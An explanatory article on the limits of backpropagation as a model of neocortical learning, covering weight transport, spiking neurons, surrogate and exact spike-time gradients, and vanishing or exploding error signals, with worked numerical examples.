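# Limits of backpropagation as an account of how the neocortex learns

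## How backpropagation works and what it would require of the neocortex

Backpropagation is an algorithm for training artificial neural networks. It works backward from the output, layer by layer, computing how each connection affects the network's error and so which way to change that connection to reduce the error. Engineers train nearly all modern networks with it. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, surveyed designs from image classifiers to models with spiking neurons and found that the largest systems still depend on backpropagation or closely related methods.

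The neocortex is the sheet of tissue that covers most of the human brain and handles much of perception, planning and language. Like an artificial neural network, it learns, and it passes signals through many stages of neurons before producing behaviour. Since the late 1980s, researchers have argued over whether it could learn by backpropagation or something close to it. Much of the argument is about what a synapse can physically detect, which way signals travel along a fibre, and how long a cell can keep a trace of its recent activity.

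(Neuroscientists also use the word "backpropagation" for an electrical pulse that travels from a neuron's cell body back into its own dendrites when the neuron fires. The training algorithm shares only the name.)

### Neurons, weights and the problem of credit

A neuron receives signals at its synapses, the junctions where the output fibre of one cell (its axon) meets the receiving branches of another (its dendrites). If the combined input pushes the cell's voltage past a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its axon to the next synapses. Synapses vary in strength, and they strengthen or weaken with experience. Most neuroscientists think these changes are the main physical basis of learning.

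An artificial network leaves out most of this biological detail. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, which represents the strength of a synapse, then adds the results and applies a function to the sum to get its output. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, the last produces the output, and any layers between them are called hidden layers.

Learning is hard in the hidden layers because a task specifies what the output units should do but not when a hidden unit should be active, so the learning procedure has to work that out. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) pointed this out in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the paper that made the algorithm famous. They trained one network to report whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its centre. No single input carries any evidence about symmetry, so direct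 connections from input to output cannot solve the task. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, backpropagation had found a solution with only two hidden units. The weights from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical pattern cancelled out and left both hidden units off.

Credit assignment is the general problem of working out which synapses should change, and in which direction, to improve the behaviour of the whole network. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) compares it to asking which moves won or lost a game of chess. The comparison suits synapses deep in a network because their effect on the output depends on the layers that follow, just as the value of an opening move depends on the moves played after it.

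### The algorithm

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. The usual textbook choice is half the squared difference between the output y and the target t, summed over the output units if there are several. The whole procedure then fits in five lines:

```
forward pass:    a_l = W_l h_{l−1}        h_l = f(a_l)
error:           E = ½ (y − t)²
output layer:    δ_L = (y − t) ∘ f′(a_L)
layers below:    δ_l = (Wᵀ_{l+1} δ_{l+1}) ∘ f′(a_l)
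weight change:   ΔW_l = −η δ_l hᵀ_{l−1}
```

In the forward pass, each layer l multiplies the activities h of the layer below by its weight matrix W to get the summed inputs a, then applies the function f to each sum. The last layer, L, produces the output y. The remaining steps run in the opposite direction, from the last layer back toward the first.

Each unit has an error signal, δ, which is the derivative of the error E with respect to the unit's summed input. It measures how much E would rise for a small rise in that input. The error would fall if the unit were less active when δ is positive, or more active when δ is negative. For an output unit, δ is easy to compute because the unit's output and target are both known. The symbol ∘ means "multiply unit by unit", and f′ is the slope of f at the unit's current input. If the slope is near zero, the unit barely responds to small changes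 in its input, so its error signal shrinks.

The fourth line is the algorithm's central step. A hidden unit can affect the error only through the units it feeds, so its error signal is the sum of their error signals, each multiplied by the weight of the connection to that unit. The superscript ᵀ, for transpose, swaps the rows and columns of the table of weights, so that the same weights used to pass activity up are used to pass errors down. Once a layer has its error signals, the layer below can compute its own, and so on back to the input.

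The last line changes each weight in proportion to the product of the error signal δ of the unit that receives the connection and the activity h of the unit that sends it. The learning rate η scales the change. The products δh form the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error would change with a small change in each weight. The minus sign moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error.

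Backpropagation is the chain rule of calculus, with the intermediate results kept and reused. Paul Werbos, David Parker and Yann Le Cun each discovered variants independently (Hinton, 1989, *Connectionist Learning Procedures*). Its appeal is efficiency. One could also find the gradient by changing each weight slightly in turn and measuring the effect on the error, but that takes at least one extra forward pass per weight. Backpropagation computes every entry of the gradient in a single backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a forward pass.

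Hinton also noticed that the backward pass closely resembles the forward pass in form, except that it carries error derivatives instead of activities and is entirely linear in them. It amounts to running a second network in the opposite direction, with the same wiring and weights but a different kind of unit.

### A network with two synapses

The smallest network that shows the difficulty has one input, one hidden unit and one output unit in a chain. The input is 1 and the target output is 2. The first weight, w1, is 0.5 and the second, w2, is 2. Both units are linear, with f(x) = x and a slope of 1.

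The forward pass gives a hidden activity of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and an output of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The output is too low by 1, and the error is ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5.

The backward pass starts with the error signal at the output, which is 1 − 2 = −1. The error signal at the hidden unit is w2 times that, or −2. Multiplying each error signal by the activity that feeds the corresponding weight gives a gradient of −2 × 1 = −2 for w1 and −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 for w2. The descent directions have the opposite sign, 2 for w1 and 0.5 for w2, so both weights should grow, and w1 should grow four times as fast.

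Changing each weight slightly confirms these numbers. Raising w1 by 0.01 changes the output to 1.02 and the error to 0.4802, a drop of about 0.02, or twice the increase in the weight. Raising w2 by 0.01 instead lowers the error by about 0.005, half the increase in the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of backpropagation changes w1 to 0.7 and w2 to 2.05, which raises the output to 1.435 and reduces the error from 0.5 to about 0.16.

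The correct change to w1 is 2, which is the input (1) times the shortfall at the output (1) times w2 (2). This is a problem because w2 is the strength of a different synapse, on a different cell, at the far end of the hidden neuron's axon. Daniel Yamins, a computational neuroscientist at Stanford, says in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* that a neuron may have access to its own synaptic weights but not to another neuron's.

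The first synapse would still need w2 even if the output error reached every cell in the network. Changing the example so that w2 is −2 and the target is 0 shows why.

| | w2 = 2, target 2 | w2 = −2, target 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 |
| w1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hidden activity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output | 1 | −1 |
| Output minus target | −1 | −1 |
| Descent direction for w1 | 2 | −2 |

Everything physically present at the first synapse is the same in both columns, and so is the error at the output. But w1 must rise in one network and fall in the other, only because w2 has a different sign in each.

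A local rule is a learning rule that uses only quantities physically available at the synapse and its two neurons. The best-known local rules are Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another. Carpenter (1992) explains in *Neural Network Models for Pattern Recognition and Associative Memory* that the change in a weight under Hebbian rules depends on the sending cell's signal, the receiving cell's activity and the weight itself. Error correction needs a further term that carries information about the error, which Hebbian rules lack and which the network has to compute elsewhere and deliver to the synapse. Backpropagation computes this term but has no obvious way of getting it there.

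Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that local computations in parallel hardware could carry out the weight change. That is reasonable for a chip, where a designer can run a wire in each direction and copy a number from one end to the other, but a neuron's axon transmits in only one direction.

### One number for everyone, or one for each

The table also shows why it matters whether the teaching signal is a scalar, with one number sent to all neurons, or a vector, with a separate number for each neuron.

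The brain certainly has something like the scalar kind of signal. When an action turns out better than expected, cells deep in the brain release dopamine. The neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema told Quanta Magazine that this chemical messenger "floods the whole brain". Hinton made the same distinction between learning procedures in his 1989 survey. Reinforcement procedures need only a single scalar evaluation of the output, while supervised ones need a teacher to specify the whole desired output vector.

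The backward pass turns the error E, a single number, into a vector with a separate δ for every unit. Suppose the small network had a second hidden unit, connected to the output with a weight of −1, and the output error was still −1. The error signals for the two hidden units would be −2 and +1, so the first should become more active and the second less. A single number broadcast to both units cannot express that difference, though a network can still learn from such a number by trial and error, usually slowly. Much of the biological question is therefore whether anything in the cortex carries individual error signals to individual cells.

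### The neocortex, as far as it matters here

The human neocortex is a few millimetres thick. Anatomists divide it into six layers, numbered from the surface inward, which differ in their cell types and in where their fibres come from and go. The most common cells are pyramidal neurons. They are the main excitatory cells, meaning that their spikes make other cells more likely to fire. A pyramidal neuron's basal dendrites spread out near the cell body, while its long apical dendrite rises toward the surface and branches there.

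The sheet divides into areas across its surface. Signals from the eye arrive first at the primary visual cortex at the back of the head, where neurons respond to simple things such as edges. The signals then pass through further areas, and neurons in the later ones respond to whole objects or faces. The areas form only a rough hierarchy, because many connections skip stages or link areas at about the same level.

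Most cortical areas that send fibres forward also receive fibres back, and many of these feedback fibres end near the surface, among the tips of the apical dendrites. This downward route makes backpropagation attractive as a theory, but the feedback runs through separate axons with their own synapses, and we can't tell what signals they carry just from the fact that they exist. Areas also communicate indirectly through the thalamus, a structure in the middle of the brain that passes sensory signals to the cortex and receives a great deal of input back from it.

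"Layer" means different things in artificial networks and in the cortex. The layers of an artificial network are successive stages of a computation. The six layers of the cortex are depths within one piece of tissue, so layer 4 is not the fourth stage of a computation. A signal that enters a cortical area circulates among several layers through dense local loops before it leaves. The closest biological counterpart to a network layer is a whole area, or perhaps one population of pyramidal neurons within it, though even that is a loose match.

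### How the doubt arose, and why it reopened

Near the end of their 1986 paper introducing backpropagation, Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that the procedure, in its current form, "is not a plausible model of learning in brains". They hoped its success would encourage people to look for more plausible ways of doing gradient descent.

The objection that lasted came from Stephen Grossberg of Boston University. Grossberg (1987), in *Competitive Learning*, compared backpropagation with several other models of learning, including his own adaptive resonance theory. As Kolen and Pollack (1994) summarize the objection in *Backpropagation without weight transport*, backpropagation uses the same connections to compute both activities and errors, so information would have to flow both ways through synapses, which biology does not seem to allow. The problem is called weight transport, meaning that backpropagation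 needs feedback connections with the same strengths as the forward ones. Carpenter, a longtime collaborator of Grossberg, describes it as using the forward weights "in a second place" to filter the error. In the two-synapse network, the return path must also use the weight w2.

More than thirty years later, Grossberg (2020) raises the same objection in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, arguing that the error arises in one place, the adjustable weights are in another, and the model has no pathway that could naturally carry the error to the weights. Grossberg has a rival theory to defend, adaptive resonance, and a 1988 paper lists 17 differences between it and backpropagation. But the weight transport problem is visible in backpropagation's own equations and does not depend on the merits of adaptive resonance.

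Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had turned to neuroscience by then and brought the doubts to a wide audience. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) judged most of the new networks "unrealistic in important respects". He also thought it "unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation", as quoted in Quanta Magazine.

Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, called backpropagation implausible as a biological model in a survey the same year. There was no evidence that synapses could work in reverse, or that a neuron could pass error derivatives backward by a linear rule while passing activity forward by a nonlinear one. He advised treating backpropagation as a demonstration of what gradient descent can achieve, without implying that the brain does it in the same way. As late as 2017, in an interview that Grossberg quotes, Hinton said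 he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and did not think the brain worked that way.

In their 2020 review *Backpropagation and the brain*, Lillicrap, Santoro, Hinton and colleagues concede that it is hard to see how feedback connections in the cortex could deliver the error signals that strict versions of backpropagation require. They propose that feedback instead changes the activity of neurons, and that the difference between activity with and without feedback serves as a local approximation to the error signal.

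On their account, neuroscience had since advanced and artificial networks had become spectacularly successful. That success is weaker evidence that the brain uses backpropagation than it seems. Konrad Kording, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that backpropagation is useful and evolution presumably arrives at useful things. He may be right, but the success of artificial networks shows that gradients are useful and leaves open whether living tissue can compute them.

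Backpropagation does not require labelled data, so one old objection to it has lost most of its force. The objection was that backpropagation needs a teacher to supply the right answer for every input, and the brain has no such teacher. Hinton complained about this reliance on labelled data in the 2017 interview. Lillicrap and colleagues reply in their supplement that backpropagation seems to need labels only because it first appeared in a supervised setting. A network can take its targets from the data, for instance by predicting one part of an input from the rest, or the next moment from the last. All of the most powerful unsupervised methods that Lillicrap and colleagues knew of used backpropagation. Where the targets come from is therefore a separate question from how errors reach the deep synapses, and only the second question is specific to backpropagation.

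### What counts as "backprop-like"

Lillicrap and colleagues defend the claim that the cortex learns in a backprop-like way, which is looser than claiming that it runs backpropagation. They call learning backprop-like if feedback connections supply neurons deep in the network with signals that approximate the errors backpropagation would compute, and synapses use those signals to change in roughly the right direction. The gradient need not be exact, the feedback weights need not match the forward weights, and the network need not transmit explicit error values.

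A looser claim is harder to refute, and finding that cortical learning correlates with the gradient would do little to support it. Any rule that lowers the error through small weight changes must move the weights at least partly along the descent direction. In the two-synapse network, raising the weights in the proportion 1 to 1, instead of 2 to 0.5, also reduces the error if the steps are small. The correlation would therefore show little more than that cortical learning reduces error. The distinctive part of the claim is that feedback brings each neuron its own signal, which depends on the effect of the neuron's output further along. If w2 had been negative, for example, the signal at the first synapse would have had to change sign.

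*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) names three obstacles to backpropagation in the neocortex: global coordination, long-range communication and the symmetry of forward and backward weights. Going through the equations term by term, and also considering time and resources, gives six requirements.

1. A derivative for each unit: the slope f′, which the error signal needs at every step.
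2. Errors that survive depth, so that the signal is still usable after passing through many layers.
3. Matching feedback weights, so that Wᵀ on the way down agrees with W on the way up.
4. Errors kept apart from activity, although the same neurons must take part in both.
5. Storage over time: each activity h must remain available until the corresponding error arrives.
6. Affordable cost, in computation, memory and energy.

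## Spiking neurons and the missing derivative

At every layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by f′, the slope of a unit's output with respect to its input. This slope is easy to compute for the smooth units of most artificial networks. But a cortical neuron either fires or stays silent at any given moment, and a slightly stronger input usually doesn't change which. The slope is therefore usually zero, and a zero anywhere along a path stops the error signal from reaching earlier units through that path.

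### The integrate-and-fire neuron

The usual simplified model of a spiking cell is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps track of one quantity, the voltage V across the cell's membrane:

```
between spikes:   τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I
spike:            S = Θ(V − θ)      where Θ(x) = 1 if x ≥ 0, otherwise 0
after a spike:    V → V_reset
```

Input current I, scaled by the membrane's resistance R, raises the voltage V, and a leak pulls it back toward its resting value. The time constant τ, often about 10 milliseconds in models, sets how quickly the effect of past input fades, so inputs have to arrive close together to add up. When V reaches the threshold θ, the neuron emits a spike (S = 1) and its voltage resets.

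Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, showed that dividing time into small steps turns a network of spiking neurons into a recurrent network, whose state at each step depends on its state at the step before. Standard training methods for recurrent networks then apply, except that they require the derivative of the step function Θ, which is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined.

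Suppose the hidden unit of the two-synapse network has a threshold of 1, and consider a single moment, so that leak and reset play no part. The hidden unit's input is still 0.5, so it doesn't fire. The output is 0 instead of 2, and the error is ½(0 − 2)² = 2. Raising w1 to 0.51 or even 0.9 changes nothing. At w1 = 1 the unit fires, the output jumps to 2 and the error drops to zero. But the gradient at w1 = 0.5 is zero, so gradient descent never moves w1 toward that solution. The second weight doesn't change either, because its gradient is the output's error signal times the hidden activity, which is 0. Engineers call a unit in this state a dead neuron.

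Larger networks have the same problem. Neftci and colleagues traced the error of a small spiking classifier along a line from its untrained to its trained weights and found plateaus where the gradient was zero.

### Noise and averaging

Many real neurons respond differently when the same stimulus is repeated. If firing is partly random, its probability can rise smoothly with the input even though each spike is all-or-none. Modellers call this escape noise, because the cell sometimes fires before its voltage reaches the threshold.

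Suppose the hidden unit fires with probability σ((input − 1)/0.25), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. At an input of 0.5 the unit fires with probability 0.12, and the slope of the curve is 0.42. Each spike lowers the error from 2 to 0, so the expected error falls at a rate of 0.84 as w1 increases.

| w1 | Error with a sharp threshold | Firing probability with noise | Expected error with noise |
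|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.12 | 1.76 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The smooth quantity here is an average over many trials, and on any one trial the unit either fires or doesn't. A network could estimate the slope by repeating the same input many times, but that is slow. Hidden layers add another difficulty, which Gygax and Zenke (2024) explain in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*. The chain rule breaks a gradient into a product of simple terms, one per layer. In a noisy network those terms depend on one another, and the average of a product of dependent terms is generally not the product of their averages. The gradient of the expected error still exists, but backpropagation's efficient layer-by-layer calculation no longer gives it.

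Averaging over time also smooths the response. In many neuron models, the firing rate rises smoothly with input once the cell is above threshold. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks*, take a running average of each neuron's spikes, weighting recent spikes most, and prove that at every time step this average moves toward the output of a matching network whose units take continuous values between 0 and 1. If the input holds steady and the connections among the neurons are weak enough, the average ends up within a band around that output. A longer time constant narrows the band but slows the approach.

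Engineers can therefore train an ordinary network with backpropagation and then replace its units with spiking neurons. The brain has no smooth copy of itself to train first, so this method does not model how the cortex learns. But the proof does show that a neuron's output, though all-or-none over a millisecond or so, can be graded over a longer window. Neftci and colleagues point out that estimating a firing rate requires either many spikes from one cell, which takes time, or a large population of cells.

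### Surrogate gradients

The most popular fix leaves the neurons alone and changes the calculus. A surrogate gradient is a smooth stand-in for the derivative of a spike, used only when computing weight changes:

```
forward pass:              S = Θ(V − θ)
true error signal:         δ = (Wᵀ δ_next) ∘ Θ′(V − θ)     zero away from threshold
surrogate error signal:    δ = (Wᵀ δ_next) ∘ g(V − θ)
```

The function g is typically a bump centered on the threshold, such as g(x) = 1/(β|x| + 1)², where β sets how narrow the bump is. Neurons still send each other all-or-none spikes, but during the backward pass the algorithm treats a neuron near its threshold as if a small change in its input would slightly change its output. Neftci and colleagues reviewed work using triangular, exponential and other bumps, and judged that success does not depend crucially on the choice of shape.

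The method can make the dead unit in the two-synapse network fire. Here g is the slope of the noise curve above, but the unit itself fires without noise. The error signal at the output is −2. Multiplying by w2 gives −4, and multiplying by the surrogate slope of 0.42 gives −1.68, so w1 should rise. With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 goes from 0.5 to 0.67, then 0.93, then 1.33, where the unit fires and the error is zero.

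The second weight stays at 2 throughout because the hidden unit was silent whenever there was an error to correct. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) states more generally that surrogates let errors pass back through silent neurons, but a synapse still changes only if the neuron sending to it has spiked.

Researchers took longer to work out what surrogate gradients compute. Gygax and Zenke show that, for a single neuron, the surrogate slope is exactly the slope of a noisy neuron's expected output, provided g matches the escape noise. That is why 0.42 appears in both calculations above. The resulting weight change can still be wrong. In the example, the surrogate gives a descent direction of 1.68 for w1, twice the true rate of 0.84 for the noisy unit, because it uses the steepness of the error at an output of 0 and ignores how the error flattens as the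 output approaches 2.

For deeper networks, Gygax and Zenke connect surrogates to a method for differentiating programs that make random choices. The method runs the noisy network once and keeps the spikes that occurred, then computes the slope of each layer's expected response given the actual spikes in the layer below. If the noise matches the surrogate, the product of these slopes is the surrogate gradient. This estimate is biased, but it varies much less from run to run than one made by comparing separate noisy trials.

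Most spiking networks in engineering have no noise, and there the theory gives less comfort. Gygax and Zenke built a network of five weights with steep but smooth units, so that a true gradient existed for comparison. With a surrogate a quarter as steep as the real response, the computed derivative for the first weight had the wrong sign. They also added up the surrogate slopes around a closed loop in the space of weights. A true gradient gives zero, just as a walk that ends where it began involves no net climb, but the surrogate did not. It is therefore not the gradient of any error function, and following it need not lead to a minimum. Neftci and colleagues had suggested thinking of it as the gradient of a "virtual surrogate loss", a picture that works along a single line through the space of weights but fails in general. (Zenke is an author of both papers.)

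In practice the flaw seems to matter little. When Gygax and Zenke trained noisy and noise-free versions of a network with three hidden layers to recognise spoken digits, the two scored 85.1% and 84.3% on test recordings, a difference within the spread between runs. This tolerance makes the biological problem easier, because a cell could supply a rough bump-shaped approximation much more easily than the exact derivative.

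### Exact gradients through spike times

Whether a spike occurs is all-or-none, but *when* it occurs varies smoothly. If an input weight grows slightly, the voltage climbs faster and crosses the threshold sooner. Differentiating the condition V = θ gives the change in the spike time t:

```
dt/dw = − (∂V/∂w) / (dV/dt)      evaluated at the moment of crossing
```

Wunderlich and Pehle (2020), in *Event-Based Backpropagation can compute Exact Gradients for Spiking Neural Networks*, turned this into an algorithm called EventProp. The forward pass records when each neuron fired and how much current it was receiving. The backward pass runs in reversed time, and each neuron's error variables evolve smoothly between jumps at the recorded spikes. The algorithm uses no smoothing or substitution. On a test circuit of two neurons, its gradients agreed with brute-force numerical estimates to within one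 part in ten million.

The formula also shows where the method breaks down. Suppose a weight shrinks until the peak voltage just reaches the threshold. At that peak dV/dt is zero, so the derivative of the spike time becomes infinite. If the weight shrinks any further, the spike disappears, along with its later effects. Wunderlich and Pehle note that these critical points occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of weights, so a network will almost never be exactly at one. But learning still has to cross them, and the gradient on one side can't be used to predict what happens on the other. For the silent unit in the two-synapse network, the exact gradient is still zero, because there is no spike whose time could shift. Even where the gradient is exact, the network may not learn well. *Loss shaping enhances exact gradient learning with Eventprop in spiking neural networks* (2022) reports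 better training after changing the error function.

Klos and Memmesheimer (2023), in *Smooth Exact Gradient Descent Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, trace the sudden appearance of spikes to the integrate-and-fire model itself. They use a quadratic neuron, whose voltage follows dV/dt = V(V − 1) + I. Once V is high enough, it drives its own rise, as the voltage of a real neuron does at the start of a spike. In the model, V reaches infinity in a finite time, which counts as the spike, so it can't just touch a threshold and fall back. As the input weakens, the spike comes later, until it falls after the end of the trial and can no longer affect anything. Spikes appear and disappear only at the end of the trial, and their times change smoothly within it.

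This handles spike removal but still doesn't make a silent neuron start firing. To fix that, Klos and Memmesheimer continue the calculation past the end of the trial, adding extra drive until every neuron has produced enough "pseudospikes". Learning can then shift these earlier until they become real spikes. A three-layer network that began almost entirely silent learned to classify handwritten digits with 97.3% accuracy.

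A living cortex has no end of trial, and pseudospikes exist only in the computer's calculation, so this is not a proposal for how neurons learn. Klos and Memmesheimer also limited their trials to at most ten membrane time constants, about 100 milliseconds, because gradients in spiking networks can explode over longer periods. Still, their result shows that part of the discontinuity comes from a modelling shortcut. Detailed biophysical models such as Hodgkin and Huxley's also show this, because in them the voltage rises through a spike along a smooth, though very steep, curve.

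### Accuracy on ImageNet

The standard large test is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A network's score is the percentage of 50,000 other images that it labels correctly. Spiking networks lagged on this test for years. *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026) describes recent gains by spiking transformers, which are based on the architecture behind today's language models. Spikformer reached 74.81%, and several later designs passed 80%.

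*SpiLiFormer* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest score here, with 86.66% of the images labelled correctly. Its network was trained from scratch with surrogate gradients and used all-or-none spikes and four time steps per image. In the paper's comparison, a Swin transformer, which is a non-spiking network with more parameters, scored 84.5% at the same image size.

| Network | Signals during training | Parameters (millions) | Image width (pixels) | Accuracy |
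|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEW-ResNet-152 | spikes | 60 | 224 | 69.3% |
| Spikformer | spikes | 66 | 224 | 74.8% |
| E-SpikeFormer | whole numbers | 173 | 384 | 86.2% |
| SpiLiFormer | spikes | 70 | 384 | 86.7% |
| Swin-B (not spiking) | continuous values | 88 | 384 | 84.5% |

CAFormer, an ordinary network of about the same size as Swin, outperforms it. *Scaling Spike-driven Transformer with Efficient Spike Firing Approximation Training* (Yao, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) lists CAFormer's score as 85.2%, with 56 million parameters and smaller images. The best spiking networks now seem to perform about as well as good ordinary networks of moderate size.

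Each unit in their own E-SpikeFormer, however, sends a whole number during training, for instance from 0 to 8, and the network replaces that number with a burst of spikes only afterward. A 10-million-parameter network scored 71.3% when Yao and colleagues trained it with all-or-none spikes and 77.8% when they trained it with whole numbers. Rounding to whole numbers is still a step function with no useful derivative, so the method also needs a surrogate, but its steps are finer than a neuron's all-or-none spikes.

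Training recipes also affect accuracy. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Attention Locality in Spiking Transformers*, retrained several spiking transformers from scratch. The best reached about 79%, even with an improved attention mechanism. *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports 79.9% for a version of the same design, QKFormer, with a surrogate that handles changes in threshold better. These networks used smaller images than SpiLiFormer, but that probably explains only part of the gap, since E-SpikeFormer gained about one point from the larger size. Researchers are still improving the surrogates, and *Advancing Direct Training for Spiking Neural Networks with Circulate-Firing Neurons* (2026) has the network learn their shape.

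Even 79% would have been a respectable score for an ordinary network not long ago, and it is far higher than a network with dead gradients could reach. However, all of these networks learned on computers that could apply the forward weights in reverse, so their accuracy is evidence only about the problem of the missing derivative.

### Where a living neuron could find the slope

Gradients can train spiking networks, but it remains an open question whether a neuron could supply its own synapses with the slope that this training uses. Al Mubasher and Awad grade the biological realism of a network's neurons separately from that of its learning rule, which keeps the two issues distinct.

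The surrogate slope itself looks like something a cell could provide. It depends only on V − θ, which is how far the receiving neuron's voltage lies from its threshold, and both quantities belong to that neuron. SuperSpike, a learning rule that Neftci and colleagues describe, exploits this. For a neuron with a known target, the weight change has three factors:

```
Δw  ∝  error  ×  smoothed [ g(V) × trace of the sending neuron's recent spikes ]
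```

The synapse can detect the sending neuron's spikes directly and get the slope from the receiving neuron's voltage. It can store the product of the two as an eligibility trace, a temporary mark that lets a later signal change the synapse. Only the error, which that later signal carries, has to come from elsewhere. E-prop extends this idea to networks with loops.

At many excitatory synapses in the cortex, a channel called the NMDA receptor lets calcium into the receiving cell only if the sending cell has released its transmitter and the local voltage is already raised. The calcium then helps trigger a lasting change in the synapse's strength. The calcium signal therefore combines presynaptic activity with postsynaptic voltage, much as the bracketed term in SuperSpike does.

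Gygax and Zenke cite theoretical work by Brea and colleagues that relates escape noise in shallow networks to the voltage-triplet rule, a model of plasticity in which the receiving cell's voltage partly determines how a synapse changes. Experimenters can measure how a neuron's chance of firing rises with its voltage. If the correspondence holds in cortex, the slope of that curve should match the voltage dependence of plasticity in the same cell. Surrogate training is tolerant enough that learning would not need a close match, but that tolerance also means a loose match would be weak evidence.

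An integrate-and-fire model treats a neuron as a single point with one voltage. But a cortical pyramidal neuron has long dendrites, and the voltage at a distant synapse can differ considerably from the voltage near the cell body, where spikes start. The signals available at such a synapse may reflect activity in its own stretch of dendrite but not how close the cell is to firing.

The equations reveal a more serious gap. Backpropagation uses each neuron's slope twice, once to change that neuron's own synapses and again in the error signal it passes to the layer below. Voltage-dependent plasticity could account for the first use but not the second, because the feedback pathway must also scale the error signal by how close each neuron is to threshold, and a voltage-sensitive synapse on the receiving cell doesn't provide that scaling.

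So spikes do not rule out learning by gradients, and cortical neurons plausibly have a rough version of the slope available where their own synapses need it. The remaining objection concerns the slope's second use, in computing the errors sent to deeper layers. That use never arises in the two-synapse network, which has only one hidden unit. There the voltage could signal to the first synapse that the hidden unit is close to firing, but updating that synapse would still require the output's error and the sign and size of w2.

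## Error signals that vanish or explode across layers

In a network with several hidden layers, backpropagation multiplies an error signal by many weights and activation-function slopes as it sends the signal back. If most of these are below 1, the signal shrinks toward zero and the early layers barely learn. If most are above 1, the signal grows until the weight changes are too large to be useful.

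### A product with many factors

In a chain with one unit per layer, the arithmetic is:

```
one layer back:    δ_l = w_{l+1} f′(a_l) δ_{l+1}
k layers back:     δ_{L−k} = δ_L × (product of k weights) × (product of k slopes)
```

Networks of the 1980s mostly used sigmoid units, whose output follows the S-shaped curve σ. Its slope is σ(1 − σ), which is never more than 0.25. So even if every weight is 1, ten layers multiply the error by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. The error shrinks much faster when units are almost fully on. At an output of 0.95 the slope is 0.0475, and ten such layers leave less than a ten-trillionth of the error.

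The two-synapse network shows how errors explode, because its weight of 2 doubled the output error of −1 as it passed backward. If the chain had more linear hidden units, each feeding the next through a weight of 2, the error would double at every step, reaching −1,024 after ten steps and about −1 billion after thirty. To keep an error within a factor of ten of its original size over 100 layers, the average factor per layer has to lie between about 0.98 and 1.02.

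Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi reached a similar result in 1994, in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult*. Both works concerned recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step. Bengio and colleagues found that gradients vanish partly because of what makes a network's memory reliable. To hold information despite noise, a network must pull its state back after each small disturbance. This also erases the effect of small early changes, which is what the gradient measures.

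### How engineers mostly solved it

The remedies all bring the factor at each layer closer to 1.

Rectified units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so their slope is either 0 or 1. The slopes of active units therefore don't shrink an error as it travels back through them. Silent units block the error, but a wide layer has plenty of other routes.

Careful initialisation can keep the weights from making error signals vanish or explode. Suppose each layer has N rectified units and the weights are random, with mean zero and variance v. Each error signal is a sum of N random terms, and about half the units are active, so the mean square of the error signals is multiplied by N × v × ½ at each layer. Choosing v = 2/N makes this factor 1.

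Training soon moves the weights away from their initial values, so most deep networks also normalise each layer's activities by dividing them by their typical size. If a layer's weights double, its activities double too, and the division cancels the change. The backward pass divides the errors by the same amount, so they don't double either.

Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so that the layer only has to compute a correction F:

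```
forward:     h_{l+1} = h_l + F(h_l)
backward:    δ_l = δ_{l+1} + (F′)ᵀ δ_{l+1}
```

One copy of the error now passes straight through each layer, however small F′ is. But activities and gradients explode with depth in residual networks that lack normalisation, as *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) points out. If each correction is random and about as large as the signal it joins, the squared size of the signal doubles at every layer, and over 100 layers the signal grows about 10¹⁵-fold. If the corrections are multiplied by 1/√100, the squared size grows by only 1% per layer, or about 2.7-fold over 100 layers.

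By 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues were using these tools to train networks of 152 layers on ImageNet. Even without residual connections, extra depth now reduces accuracy only slightly on easy tasks. In *Error Highways*, Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026) used backpropagation to train plain networks of rectified, normalised units on handwritten digits, and accuracy fell only from 98% with 4 layers to 95% with 128. Errors can still vanish or explode in badly scaled networks, but this is no longer a general limit of backpropagation.

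The cortex may have counterparts to some of these tools. Many of its connections skip areas, and neurons in many areas respond roughly as if their input were divided by the activity of their neighbours. But both findings concern signals about the world, and nobody knows whether similar mechanisms keep error signals from vanishing or exploding.

### Errors as firing rates

Computers also have the advantage that they can multiply a tiny error back up without losing precision, because a standard 32-bit floating-point number stores one millionth to about seven significant digits, just as it stores 1. Popular training methods do roughly this when they divide each weight's change by the typical size of its recent gradients.

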